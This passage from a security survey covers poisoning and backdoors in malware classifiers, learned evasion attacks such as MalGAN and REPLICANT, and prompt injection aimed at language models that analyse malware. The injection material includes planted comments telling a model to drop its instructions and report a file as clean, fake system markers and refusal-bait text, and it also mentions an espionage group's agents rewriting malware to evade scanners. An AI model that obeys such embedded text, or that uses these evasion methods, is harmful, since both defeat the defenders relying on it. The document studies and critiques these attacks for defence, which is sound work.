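A well-blended poisoned file can look like any other harmless program, so a defender may learn more from its origin than from its contents. A company that records who supplied each file, and when, can limit how much any one source contributes, hold back a sudden batch of similar files, and remove the files from any source that turns out to be hostile. Severi and colleagues point out that security companies often also have a small collection of files from trusted sources, which they can use to check a new model.

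A limit on how many files each source can submit would have to be very strict to stop 100 apps, and an attacker can spread them over many accounts. A company also can't refuse all files from strangers, because it needs the unusual harmless programs that only strangers have. Testing the model on a trusted collection of files reveals general damage, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the files happens to contain the trigger.

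Separating the training data by time or source can also help. Cretu's group, whose work Severi and colleagues describe, trained many small models on different portions of network traffic and used their votes to decide which data to discard. If the poison is confined to a few portions, the models trained on the others can outvote the poisoned ones. An attacker who adds a little poison to every portion avoids being outvoted.

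A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it from the model. Fine-pruning, for example, cuts out the parts of a neural network that the backdoor uses. Most removal methods come from research on images and apply only to neural networks, so they do not work on a classifier built from decision trees. A defender who does not know the trigger also has no simple way to check that the backdoor is gone. Training a new model on trusted data is certain to remove the backdoor if the data are clean, but the new model will have seen far fewer kinds of software.

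### Evidence from real systems

Severi and colleagues note that people now consider poisoning one of the most relevant threats to machine learning in commercial use. But there is much less public evidence of real poisoning attacks on security classifiers than that concern would suggest.

The best-known case is in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They traced it to many files that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal within a short time. The files were variants of a single ransomware program, and the uploader had apparently made them with a tool that rewrites code automatically. Many didn't run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as members of the family.

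The case confirms that a stranger can put misleading files into a shared feed and that vendors will label them accordingly. It is weaker evidence of a successful attack on a detector, because nobody established who uploaded the files or why, or showed that a classifier missed any malware as a result. Broken files labeled "ransomware" would be more likely to make a classifier less accurate at recognizing that family, or to cause false alarms, than to let malware through. No public case shows a criminal planting a clean-label backdoor like those Severi and Yang tested.

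Criminals may have little need for a backdoor. It requires them to upload files, wait for the vendor to retrain, and hope that the vendor uses both the files and the features they expected, while evasion can work the same day. But the lack of known cases could also mean that successful backdoors have gone unnoticed, because the detector's accuracy on ordinary files would stay the same and the vendor would see only a few missed samples among the many that every detector misses.

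## Learned models that attack learned detectors

An attacker who searches for a way to disguise one malicious file usually has to start again with the next. Several research groups have therefore trained a second model to attack the detector, so that what it learns from some malware carries over to the rest. Machine learning is then both the tool and the target, which Schröer and colleagues classify as case C3.

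### MalGAN

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, the best-known example. MalGAN represents a program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. The attacker knows these features and can get the detector's verdict on any program, but knows nothing else about the detector.

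MalGAN consists of two neural networks. The generator takes the features of a malware sample and ten random numbers, which let it produce different disguises for the same sample. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the attacker adds any feature that scores above 0.5 and removes none. The second network, a surrogate called the substitute detector, learns to imitate the real detector's verdicts on harmless programs and on the generator's latest output.

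Training alternates between the two. The substitute detector learns from a new batch of verdicts, and the generator then learns to lower the average of

log *D*(max(*m*, *o*)),

where *m* is the malware's original features, *o* is the generator's output, and *D* is the substitute's estimate of the probability that the program is malicious. Taking the larger of *m* and *o* keeps every original feature in place. Training uses the unrounded output, because a rounded one would give the generator no gradient to follow.

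Suppose the generator is attacking the six-feature detector from earlier, and it outputs 0.8 for version information, 0.7 for a graphical library and 0.3 for a help file. Rounding adds the first two, and the malware scores 2.5, so the detector still flags it. That result becomes training data for the substitute. If the substitute's gradient indicates that a help file would lower the score, training raises the generator's 0.3. Once it passes 0.5, rounding adds the help file too, the score falls to 2.0, and the detector no longer flags the malware. Because training changed the generator's weights, it will tend to add a help file to similar malware too.

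Hu and Tan used 180,000 programs from a sharing website, about 30% of them malware, and attacked six kinds of classifier. Before the attack, the classifiers caught 92% to 96% of the malware in the test data, and afterward none caught more than 0.2%. When the attacker and the detector trained on different programs, the most resistant classifier, a decision tree, still caught only 2.1%.

For comparison, the MalGAN study trained a surrogate of a random forest on ordinary programs and attacked it with the gradient method of Grosse and colleagues. The random forest still detected 91% of the altered malware. The surrogate had learned how the forest classifies ordinary programs, which look quite different from altered malware. Retraining the surrogate on altered malware cut detection to 46% on the programs used for training but hardly changed it on new ones. MalGAN's generator also worked on new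 programs, which is the study's best evidence that the learning itself was useful.

MalGAN also needs many verdicts from the detector. Against the random forest, the detection rate approached zero after about 40 passes through the training data. Each pass included roughly 32,000 malware samples, for a total of about 1.3 million verdicts on altered malware. An attacker with a private copy of the detector could obtain that many, but one who had to query an online service would probably attract attention.

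When Hu and Tan retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output, it caught all of those examples. After MalGAN trained for one more pass, detection fell back to zero, and this cycle repeated ten times in a row. They concluded that detectors based on machine learning could hardly work against such an attacker. That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, in which the attacker had unlimited access to every new version of the detector and could add any number of features.

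The more serious objection is that MalGAN outputs only lists of feature values, and nobody built or ran the corresponding programs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore classes it as a feature-space attack. MalGAN's changes are easier to reproduce in a real file than changes to many other features, because an attacker can add an unused function to a Windows program's list of imports. But doing so also changes the file's size and structure, and a detector that examines more than the 160 functions MalGAN uses may pick up these changes.

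### An agent that edits programs

Attackers can also use reinforcement learning to modify the files themselves. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame and four colleagues trained an agent to edit Windows malware. They released the software as gym-malware, and many later attacks build on it.

The agent receives 2,350 numbers summarizing the file and picks an edit, such as packing the program, renaming a section or adding an unused import. If the detector accepts the edited file, the agent gets a reward of 10. Otherwise it gets nothing and picks another edit, up to ten per file. Over many files, the agent learns to estimate which edit is most likely to bring a reward, given a file's features. It needs only the detector's verdict on each file, not a score or any knowledge of the model.

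The target was a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files, with a threshold that caught 90% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The researchers trained four agents on different collections of malware, allowed each 50,000 edits, and tested each on 200 new samples. They also ran a version that picked edits at random.

| Malware | Evasion by the trained agent | Evasion by random edits |
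|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, an adware family | 19% | 18% |

Each test used at most 200 files, so a difference of one point is about two files, and even three points could easily be chance. The trained agent did tend to need fewer edits. For adware, its successful attacks took a median of 1.5 edits, compared with 2.5 for random choice. But training took 50,000 edits, each with a verdict from the target, while the random version needed no training.

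These evasion rates are far below MalGAN's, partly because the agent had to produce real files and could make only ten edits. When the researchers ran ten of the evasive files in a virtual machine, two did not work. They suspected that some malware breaks the rules of the file format on purpose, and that software damages such files when it reads and rebuilds them.

The researchers also retrained the detector on 1,543 of the evasive ransomware files, after which the agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. However, the editing software leaves traces, such as unusual section names, and the retrained detector may have learned to recognise these traces. That would give little protection against an attacker who used different software.

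### Domain names

Malware often has to contact its operator, and a fixed internet address is easy to block. Many malware families therefore compute a long list of domain names, and the operator registers a few of them. Detectors are designed to recognise these names by their spelling, since they tend to look less natural than names that people choose.

Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, trained a GAN to produce domain names that look natural. They first trained a network to compress and reconstruct a million popular domain names, then rearranged its parts into a generator and a detector and trained these against each other in rounds. The generator's names became harder to detect, and the detector adjusted to them.

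The names also worked against a detector that was not used in this training. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that this detector, a random forest, caught fewer of them after each round until the decline levelled off after about three rounds.

DeepDGA avoids MalGAN's main problem because almost any string of permitted characters is a usable domain name. The generator's output can therefore be used directly, without building a program to match it.

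The same property makes it easy for defenders to label the generated names as malicious and add them to another detector's training data. Anderson and colleagues tested whether this would harden detectors against malware families absent from their original training data.

An attacker may not need a GAN to evade detectors of generated domain names. CharBot, a later method also designed to evade them, involves no learning. It takes real domain names and changes two characters in each at random.

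### Learning when to ask

MalGAN and gym-malware both learned from the target's verdicts, which takes thousands or millions of queries. *REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, instead trains an agent on a surrogate detector. The agent then attacks the real detector with at most 20 queries per app.

At each step, the agent either submits the app to the real detector, which returns only a verdict, or chooses a piece of code from a harmless app and adds it. It loses a point for each change and each failed submission and gains a large reward for evasion, so it learns to submit only when success is reasonably likely.

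The experiment used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. The researchers trained seven types of classifier on three sets of features, in two different years. Any of the 42 models could be the surrogate and any could be the target, which gives 1,764 pairs. The surrogate never shared the target's training data. The attack used only malware that dated from the year after the target's training and that every classifier had caught.

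REPLICANT evaded detection with 96.6% of the malware, using 3.6 queries on average, when the surrogate and target models had the same design and features. Across all surrogate-target pairs, it succeeded with 78.8% of the malware and averaged 7.4 queries. It succeeded with 73% even when the two models differed in design, features and training year.

The best earlier attack in the comparison, based on the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, reached 65.2% across all pairs. It chose among the same pieces of code as REPLICANT, so better code does not explain REPLICANT's advantage. However, the rules did put the earlier attacks at a disadvantage, because they normally rely on scores from the target and here had to use the surrogate's.

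DRMD, a detector itself trained with reinforcement learning, stood out among the targets. Even when the surrogate matched it, the earlier method evaded it only 25% of the time and random choice 17%, while REPLICANT evaded it 90% of the time. A defender who had tested DRMD only with the older attacks would have thought it very robust.

The researchers measured these rates on altered feature values, not on rebuilt apps. They worked out beforehand how each piece of code changes an app's features, then applied those changes to the values. This is more realistic than MalGAN, because every change corresponds to code that exists. But REPLICANT takes its code from the same line of work as the transplanting software that Scano and colleagues found so unreliable, so its success rate with working apps could be noticeably lower.

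### Choosing which imports to add

The second recent study, *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, May 2026), returns to MalGAN's approach of adding functions. It aimed to make malware pass as a particular kind of harmless software, such as an office program or a security tool. The researchers collected 3,799 Windows files, 678 of them malicious, and recorded which of 2,713 functions each file imports. The target detector combined random forests with logistic regression and caught 87.5% of the malware.

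The attack first finds the harmless category that a malware sample most resembles. A generator then scores each function the sample does not import by how much adding it would help disguise the sample, and the attacker adds the highest-scoring ones. The table compares the share of malware that the detector still caught under this attack with the share it caught under two methods without a learned generator.

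| Imports added | Chosen by the generator | Most common in the chosen category | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

With 20 added imports, 99% of the malware that evaded detection was also classified in the intended category. Dautartas and colleagues suggest that a system might trust such a file more than one that was only classified as harmless, but they did not test this.

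Each test set held only about 100 malicious files, and the results varied a good deal. The middle figure in the first column, 30%, had a standard deviation of 18 points over 20 repetitions. The attacker was also stronger than the study suggests. Dautartas and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the features and has similar training data but cannot see inside the detector. Yet they trained their surrogate on the detector's full probabilities for its own training files, tuned the generator by its success in evading detection, and set no limit on queries. A real attacker who saw only verdicts would have much less information.

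They did build ten real files, each with 50 added imports, and submitted them to VirusTotal. The average number of products that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. This drop is hard to credit to the generator, because the test did not include files with randomly chosen imports. Adding imports meant rebuilding part of each file, which can defeat signatures regardless of which imports are added. In the gym-malware tests, random edits to the mixed collection lowered the median number of detections on VirusTotal from 54 to 16 out of 65, while the trained agent's edits lowered it only to 26.

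### What learning adds

The MalGAN paper does not compare its results with those of random additions, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the generator. The other three studies of altered programs made this comparison. The table gives the share of malware that evaded detection.

| Study | Limit per file | Random choice | Best method without a learned attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
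| **gym-malware** | 10 edits | 9% to 23% | Not tested | 10% to 24% |
| **REPLICANT, all pairs** | 20 queries | 59% | 65% | 79% |
| **Dautartas and colleagues** | 20 imports | 13% | 31% | 70% |

In the last row, about 13% of the malware had already escaped detection before anyone changed it, so random imports achieved nothing.

The differences between the rows probably depend on how many changes were available and how many of them worked. Few of the thousands of imports available to Dautartas and colleagues made the malware look like the chosen category, so a random handful seldom included the right ones. All the code available to REPLICANT came from harmless apps, so even a random piece often helped. The gym-malware agent chose among a few dozen broad edits, and one of them, packing, worked so often that choosing edits at random soon succeeded.

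Many of gym-malware's edits were also partly random. For example, the agent could decide to rename a section, but the software picked the new name. The same choice could succeed once and fail the next time, which made it hard for the agent to learn. Ling and colleagues describe later versions that replaced such edits with fixed ones. In another version they describe, the agent had more edits to choose from and did beat random choice. They also report that a genetic search, which uses no trained attacker, took up to half as long as random edits to produce the same number of evasive files.

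Reinforcement learning does not guarantee an advantage over random choice. The REPLICANT paper adapted five earlier agents from Windows malware to its Android test, and REPLICANT beat them by 5.6 to 22.2 percentage points. The weakest must therefore have succeeded about 57% of the time, slightly less often than random choice.

A fair comparison also has to include the effort of training. An attacker with one file to disguise might do better with a few hundred random attempts than with an agent that needs 50,000 edits to train. Training an agent makes more sense for someone who wants to disguise thousands of files, or who can train on a surrogate and can make only a few queries to the real detector.

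### Language models as evaders

MalGAN and gym-malware each had to learn about one detector from scratch. A language model already has general knowledge of code, so an attacker can ask it to rewrite a program, give it the scanner's result and ask for another rewrite. The Russian espionage group's agents in Anthropic's 2026 report worked in much the same way.

Their success shows that the method can work in a real campaign, but not how far they exploited learned classifiers, since rebuilding a program can also defeat signatures. A useful test would give random or rule-based rebuilding the same number of attempts against the same products, and record classifier and signature verdicts separately. Without that comparison, an evaluator could credit a language model with skill for succeeding in 30 attempts when blind changes would have needed only 40.

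### Whether a surrogate is a tool

Most transfer attacks use a surrogate, which is also a learned model. If training a surrogate makes an attack offensive AI, then much of the research on evasion belongs to both adversarial machine learning and offensive AI, including work that people don't usually think of as AI attacking AI.

Training a surrogate seems to count as offensive AI under the definition, since an attacker does it deliberately to get past somebody's security. Schröer and colleagues appear to agree, because their list of ways to use AI offensively includes such a case alongside MalGAN. In that case, researchers queried a Kaspersky malware detector, built an imitation of it from the answers, and developed evasive malware against the imitation.

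However, one can argue that a surrogate only estimates how the target would score a file, while a person or a fixed procedure decides what to change. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector would take the same measurements from a copy of it. If the surrogate counts as an attack tool, so should that copy, and every gradient attack would then count as using a learned model against itself.

Saying yes would leave little in C2 except padding by hand, fixed rules and direct queries. It would also move the start of offensive AI from 2008, when Golle attacked Asirra, to 2004 or earlier, because John Graham-Cumming described his second spam filter in 2004.

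If surrogates don't count, the overlap includes only models that choose the changes, such as MalGAN's generator and REPLICANT's agent. But the line between measuring and choosing is not sharp. Sorting a linear surrogate's weights by size already ranks the best changes to make, and the attacker only has to follow that order.

Under a literal reading of the definition, an attack that uses only a learned surrogate is better counted as using machine learning to attack. Whether a model also chose the changes to the malware is still worth recording separately, because it affects how dangerous the attack is. An attacker can use a surrogate alone to predict which files should pass, but REPLICANT's agent got far more malware through by continuing to choose changes in response to the target's verdicts.

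## Prompt injection against language models that analyse malware

Defenders also use language models to sort suspicious files and emails and to explain what those files and emails do. An attacker can put text in a sample for such a model to read, which is a form of prompt injection. Unlike MalGAN or REPLICANT, this needs no training or queries, and an attacker can try it by adding one comment to a script.

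### How a language model judges a sample

To analyse malware with a general-purpose language model, software sends the model a sample and a request, such as to decide whether the sample is malicious. Emails and scripts are already text, but for a compiled program the software first extracts any readable strings or translates the machine code back into something like source code. The model returns a verdict or a summary, which helps with triage, the first sorting of samples by how much attention they need.

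Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups in which a model operates the analysis tools itself, sometimes with permission to run commands on the analyst's computer.

A malicious script can contain a comment claiming that the file has passed a security review and that automated tools may skip it. The computer ignores comments when it runs the script. A naive Bayes filter would weight each of the comment's words separately, but a language model interprets the whole sentence, so the comment can mislead it or even act as an instruction. Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) explains that the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, and may follow a sentence in the file if it does not strictly separate the two. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, attributes this to the design of current language models,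 which have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

Attackers have used such text with four different aims.

| Aim | What the attacker adds | What the attacker hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Claims that the file is harmless, or instructions to report it as clean | A verdict of "harmless" |
| **Refusal** | A request on a subject that models are trained to decline | The model declines to analyse the rest of the file |
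| **Abort** | Fake error messages that seem to come from the analysis software | The model stops early or returns an incomplete analysis |
| **Dilution** | A lot of harmless material | The model overlooks the malicious part or never receives it |

When the model refuses or aborts, it produces no verdict, so the effect depends on the software around it. If that software lets through files without a verdict, either outcome is as useful to the attacker as a verdict of "harmless". If the software holds them back, the attacker gains nothing and may draw attention to the file.

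### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (April 2026) describes an experiment on persuasion that also produced evidence about dilution. Cloudflare runs network services for websites, and its Workers product runs customers' scripts on its servers. In March 2026, its researchers found a Workers script with thousands of lines of comments in several languages telling automated reviewers that the code was harmless. A first trial on short excerpts suggested that such comments made most of the cheaper models more likely to flag the code.

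The main experiment used 100 scripts that Cloudflare's blocking rules had already identified as malicious or abusive. Of these, 52 were for phishing, 35 relayed traffic, and 13 involved abusive file hosting or streaming. The researchers made 23 variants of each script, with up to 1,000 comments in one of five languages scattered through the code, and asked seven models for a verdict, which took 18,400 calls. Cloudflare does not name the models but describes three as "frontier", meaning the most capable, and four as "non-frontier", meaning faster and cheaper. The table gives the share of scripts that each model flagged when the comments were in English.

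| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier 1** | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| **Frontier 2** | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| **Frontier 3** | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| **Non-frontier 1** | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| **Non-frontier 2** | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| **Non-frontier 3** | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| **Non-frontier 4** | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments made one model perform much worse, but the average across all seven fell only from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments, the average rose to 74.6%, presumably because so many assurances look suspicious.

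Cloudflare considers the share of the file taken up by comments more important. The detection rate was 67.3% without comments and 53.3% when they made up less than 1% of the file. It rose to 77% when they made up 1% to 10%, and to 98% to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can sway a model's verdict without making the file look suspicious.

However, file size could explain most of this pattern. Twenty comments totalling 10 KB would make up about 0.25% of a 4 MB file but 17% of a file that was 50 KB without them. The group with less than 1% comments therefore contains a disproportionate number of large files, and the models missed most of those even without comments.

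| Size of script | Number of scripts | Flagged, no comments | Flagged, 1 comment | Flagged, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 100 KB** | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| **100 to 500 KB** | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **500 KB to 1 MB** | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| **1 to 3 MB** | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| **Over 3 MB** | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Scripts over 3 MB made up a third of the collection, and the models caught about 91% of the smaller scripts when there were no comments. If the large scripts made up just over half of the results in the group with less than 1% comments, detection in that group would be about 53% even if the comments had no effect. File size could also explain the high detection rates for scripts with more than 25% comments. Comments can rarely fill a quarter of a very large file, so those results must come mostly from small scripts, which the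 models nearly always caught anyway.

Comparing the same scripts with and without comments is fairer. Among the largest scripts, adding 20 comments lowered detection by about five percentage points, a much weaker effect than the headline figure suggests.

The low detection rate for large files, 12% to 18%, is more striking, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers compared different scripts instead of adding harmless code to a small script and retesting it, so the large ones may have been harder to judge for other reasons. The models could take in at most about 2.8 MB, so the software had to shorten scripts of more than 3 MB and may have cut out the malicious part. Cloudflare believes that harmless library code also dilutes a model's attention when the whole script fits, but the ten scripts between 1 and 3 MB are too few to settle that.

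The results for non-frontier 1 complicate the explanation. This model had the lowest limit, about 376 KB, yet it flagged 90% of the scripts without comments, more than any other model. If that figure covers all 100 scripts, it flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest after receiving only a small part of each. The malicious code in those scripts may have come early, or the model may flag many scripts, harmful or not. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so a model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%, and the false positive rates are unknown.

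The published numbers are also not quite consistent. Testing 23 variants of 100 scripts on seven models takes 16,100 calls, but the published figure of 18,400 would fit eight models. The results without comments include 789 valid answers, although seven models could give at most 700. Cloudflare does not explain the difference.

The language of the comments affected how often some models flagged scripts. Non-frontier 3 flagged 68% of scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82% with 1,000 Russian ones. Many of the other differences between languages were only a few percentage points, too small to draw conclusions from with 100 scripts.

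With 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes refused to answer or returned garbled text. An automated system that expects "malicious" or "harmless" might do nothing when it receives neither. Cloudflare's figures on the share of comments don't capture this risk because they exclude malformed answers.

Cloudflare sells security services and was studying its own product, using scripts chosen by its own blocking rules. It has a commercial interest in showing that the threat is real and that the company understands it. Because it did not name the models, outsiders cannot repeat the test. However, it could have drawn a more alarming conclusion than the one it reported, which was that comments had little effect on most models.

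### Attempts found in real malware and email

In June 2025, Check Point Research published an early example of malware containing a prompt injection, a Windows program whose author had apparently named it Skynet. It contained text telling a model to drop its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. When the researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the text and continued the analysis. The program seemed half-finished, and the researchers could only speculate about why its author had included the injection.

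Attackers have also tried a less direct method, hiding harmless text in phishing emails. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime described two examples in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*. One email contained part of a sportswear newsletter in size-zero type, and the other contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The recipient would not notice either passage, but software that processes the email's code would read both. Sublime's product caught both emails. Wescott told the news site IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week.

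Sublime learns most easily about the emails that its product catches, so its examples are bound to include many failed attacks. Larger counts don't solve this problem. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with hidden text. It claims that these emails bypassed filters, but the count only shows how popular the method is and doesn't measure how often it changes a verdict.

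Direct instructions made up less than 1% of the prompt injection that Sublime saw, but in June 2026 it found an email campaign that came closer to using them. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes text that posed as information from the recipient's web browser and was written in the first person, as if the model had already produced it. Sublime's product flagged these emails too.

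The same month, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a program that steals data from Macs. SentinelLABS attributed it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contained 38 fake system messages about expired access, lack of memory and repeated failures. The messages imitated the markers that analysis software may use to separate its own instructions from the sample, apparently to make a model abort or refuse the analysis.

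SentinelLABS reported no test of these messages against an AI tool. The static scanners on VirusTotal still missed the file a month after its upload, but that is not evidence that the messages worked, because they can affect only a scanner that passes them to a language model, and static scanners often miss new malware anyway.

GuardBreaker, which ESET found in August 2026, was an attempt to make a model refuse. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a script to install further malware during an attack on a target in Ukraine, and put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in one of the script's comments. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports ESET's view that the comment was meant to stop an AI system from analysing the rest of the script. The group evidently thought its target might use such a system. ESET did not show that the target had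 one, or that any model refused.

Other attackers had already tried embedding text on forbidden subjects in their malware. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), this trick is practical against simple tools that send the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, but pattern-matching and behavioural rules still work. ESET also mentions a JavaScript package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious part, apparently to use up a model's input limit.

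In October 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a wider survey in which Fetterman traced these techniques through four malware families, using 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. The oldest, FRUITSHELL, predates Check Point's sample by about five months. It contains a comment that falsely describes the script as a harmless mathematical exercise. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four authors.

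To find such samples, Talos built CAIRN, a tool that searches information about files without downloading or running them. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by an attacker. Attackers who copy the text consider it worth including, but copying may take so little effort that they never check whether it works.

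Talos tested the techniques and found that the best of them steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This suggests that the techniques can work, and it is better evidence than a comment found in a file. But the figure applies only to the best techniques, and success in a test doesn't show that they would defeat a real product.

### Whether this is evasion

Persuading a language model that malware is harmless is evasion in the sense used for older classifiers, because the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained model accepts it. This is true even if the model was trained for general use, since the software is using it to classify files as harmless or malicious. The changes are also unusually easy to make, because adding a comment cannot break a script and the attacker doesn't need the model's gradients.

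Diluting an email with harmless text is a technique older than language models. Hidden newsletter text works in the same way as the lists of innocent words that Lowd and Meek used against spam filters, and it gives the model no instruction. Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco Talos, treats it as hidden text salting, a common way to get email past many kinds of filter. Hidden text salting is the more useful description for a defender, because a model that never followed an instruction in an email could still give the harmless words too much weight.

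However, if a file exceeds the model's input limit and the software cuts off the malicious part, the attacker has exploited the software rather than a model error, because the model never received that part.

Attacks that make the model refuse or abort its analysis resemble the availability attacks in Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy, since they stop the detector from working. They evade the whole product only if the software then lets the file through. Either way, the attack exploits a learned model, because the model has failed at its task. But a defender can prevent the harmful result without changing the model.

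### Remedies

SentinelLABS and Talos advise developers to treat everything in a sample as untrusted data and never as instructions. Software can mark where the sample begins and ends, and tell the model to treat any instructions inside it as evidence about the file. This should help against simple attempts, but macOS.Gaslight contained fake markers, and a model may not always follow even the genuine ones. SentinelLABS therefore also recommends being ready to keep hostile content away from the model altogether.

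Cloudflare suggests removing comments from scripts before analysis and replacing variable names with neutral ones, since names can also contain claims about the code. Neither change affects what a script does. An attacker can still put a sentence in a string that the program uses. Emails are harder to clean this way because they consist mainly of text that the model has to read, but a filter can compare the text a recipient would see with the text in the message's code.

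Removing comments does little about large files. For these, Cloudflare recommends prioritizing the working code and leaving out known libraries, so that the model receives the part most likely to be malicious. It also suggests asking about specific abuses, such as phishing, instead of abuse in general. Cloudflare did not report tests of these remedies, so we don't know how much they would have raised the 12% to 18%.

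Injected text can also help a defender. Talos argues that it is always detectable because it has to be readable, but this seems too strong for dilution, since a passage from a novel is not suspicious in itself. Even an obvious message to AI reviewers does not prove malice, because harmless projects may contain notes for AI tools. A defender could therefore remove such text before the model reads the file and record its presence as one warning sign among others.

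Software should treat a refusal, an unfinished analysis or a malformed answer as an unresolved case. It can repeat the analysis with the suspicious text removed, pass the file to another detector, or hold it for a person to review. This would have made GuardBreaker's comment pointless even against a model that refused. However, ESET warns that attackers could deliberately trigger human review to cause delays. Trying the automatic checks first would leave fewer cases for people.

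A model that can run commands needs stricter limits, because a successful injection could make it run harmful commands as well as change its verdict. It should work in an isolated environment without access to passwords or the company's other systems.

Other layers of detection matter because text written for a language model has no effect on most of them. A sandbox records what a script does regardless of its comments, and a signature for MATCHBOIL, the malware that UAC-0099's script installed, would match with or without the request about nuclear weapons. Sublime's product flagged its examples partly because of suspicious links and unfamiliar senders, which the hidden text did not change.

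## Defences and what they cost

A detector can be robust only against a stated set of changes. Let Φ(*x*) again contain the changes an attacker can make to the malicious input *x*. A classifier with score *f* and threshold *T* is robust on that input if

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≥ *T* for every *d* in Φ(*x*).

Robustness is measured by running known attacks and seeing them fail, whereas certifying it requires a proof that no attack in a given set can succeed. The six-feature detector has a small certificate of this kind if it flags every program that scores 2.0 or more, because no combination of the three additions lets the malware pass at that threshold. The proof does not cover an attacker who removes the autostart entry.

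Defences that seemed robust when tested have often been defeated later. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that, months before a 2018 machine learning conference, researchers defeated six of nine defences accepted for it, and another thirteen defences soon afterwards. Most of those defences protected image classifiers, but malware detectors have the same problem. A detector may withstand an attack only because the tester chose an unsuitable one, as Šrndić and Laskov did when testing their PDF detector.

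### Training on attacked files

Adversarial training chooses the model's parameters *θ* to solve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *d* ∈ Φ(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*) ],

where *y* is the correct label of a training file *x*, and *L* is again the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's task, to find the permitted change that misleads the current model most. The outer minimum is the defender's task, to adjust the model so that even those changes cause few errors. Each adjustment creates new weak points, so training alternates between the two.

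Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for real programs, so defenders approximate it with the best attack they have. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, conclude that the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack limits how well adversarial training works. Adversarial training can also increase false alarms. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), earlier attempts to retrain PDF detectors on files altered to evade them drastically raised the false positive rate. Well-disguised malware shares many features with harmless files, so a model that learns to flag it may start flagging harmless files too.

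Realistic attacks are also slow. AIMED, a genetic search that edits Windows malware and checks in a sandbox that it still works, needs about 45 seconds per file. PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack that changes only feature values, needs 0.002 seconds. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested whether a model trained on impossible examples, which are quick to generate, would resist realistic ones. The table shows the share of realistically attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

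| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windows malware** | 76% | 77% | 95% |
| **Botnet traffic, Neris** | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **Botnet traffic, Virut** | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| **Botnet traffic, Rbot** | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| **Film reviews** | 5% | 9% | 18% |

For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack happened to target the same weakness as the realistic one. Both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from one network port, and the cosine similarity between their changes averaged 0.88 to 0.97. For Windows malware, the similarity averaged only 0.39, so the model learned to resist changes that the realistic attack did not make. Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

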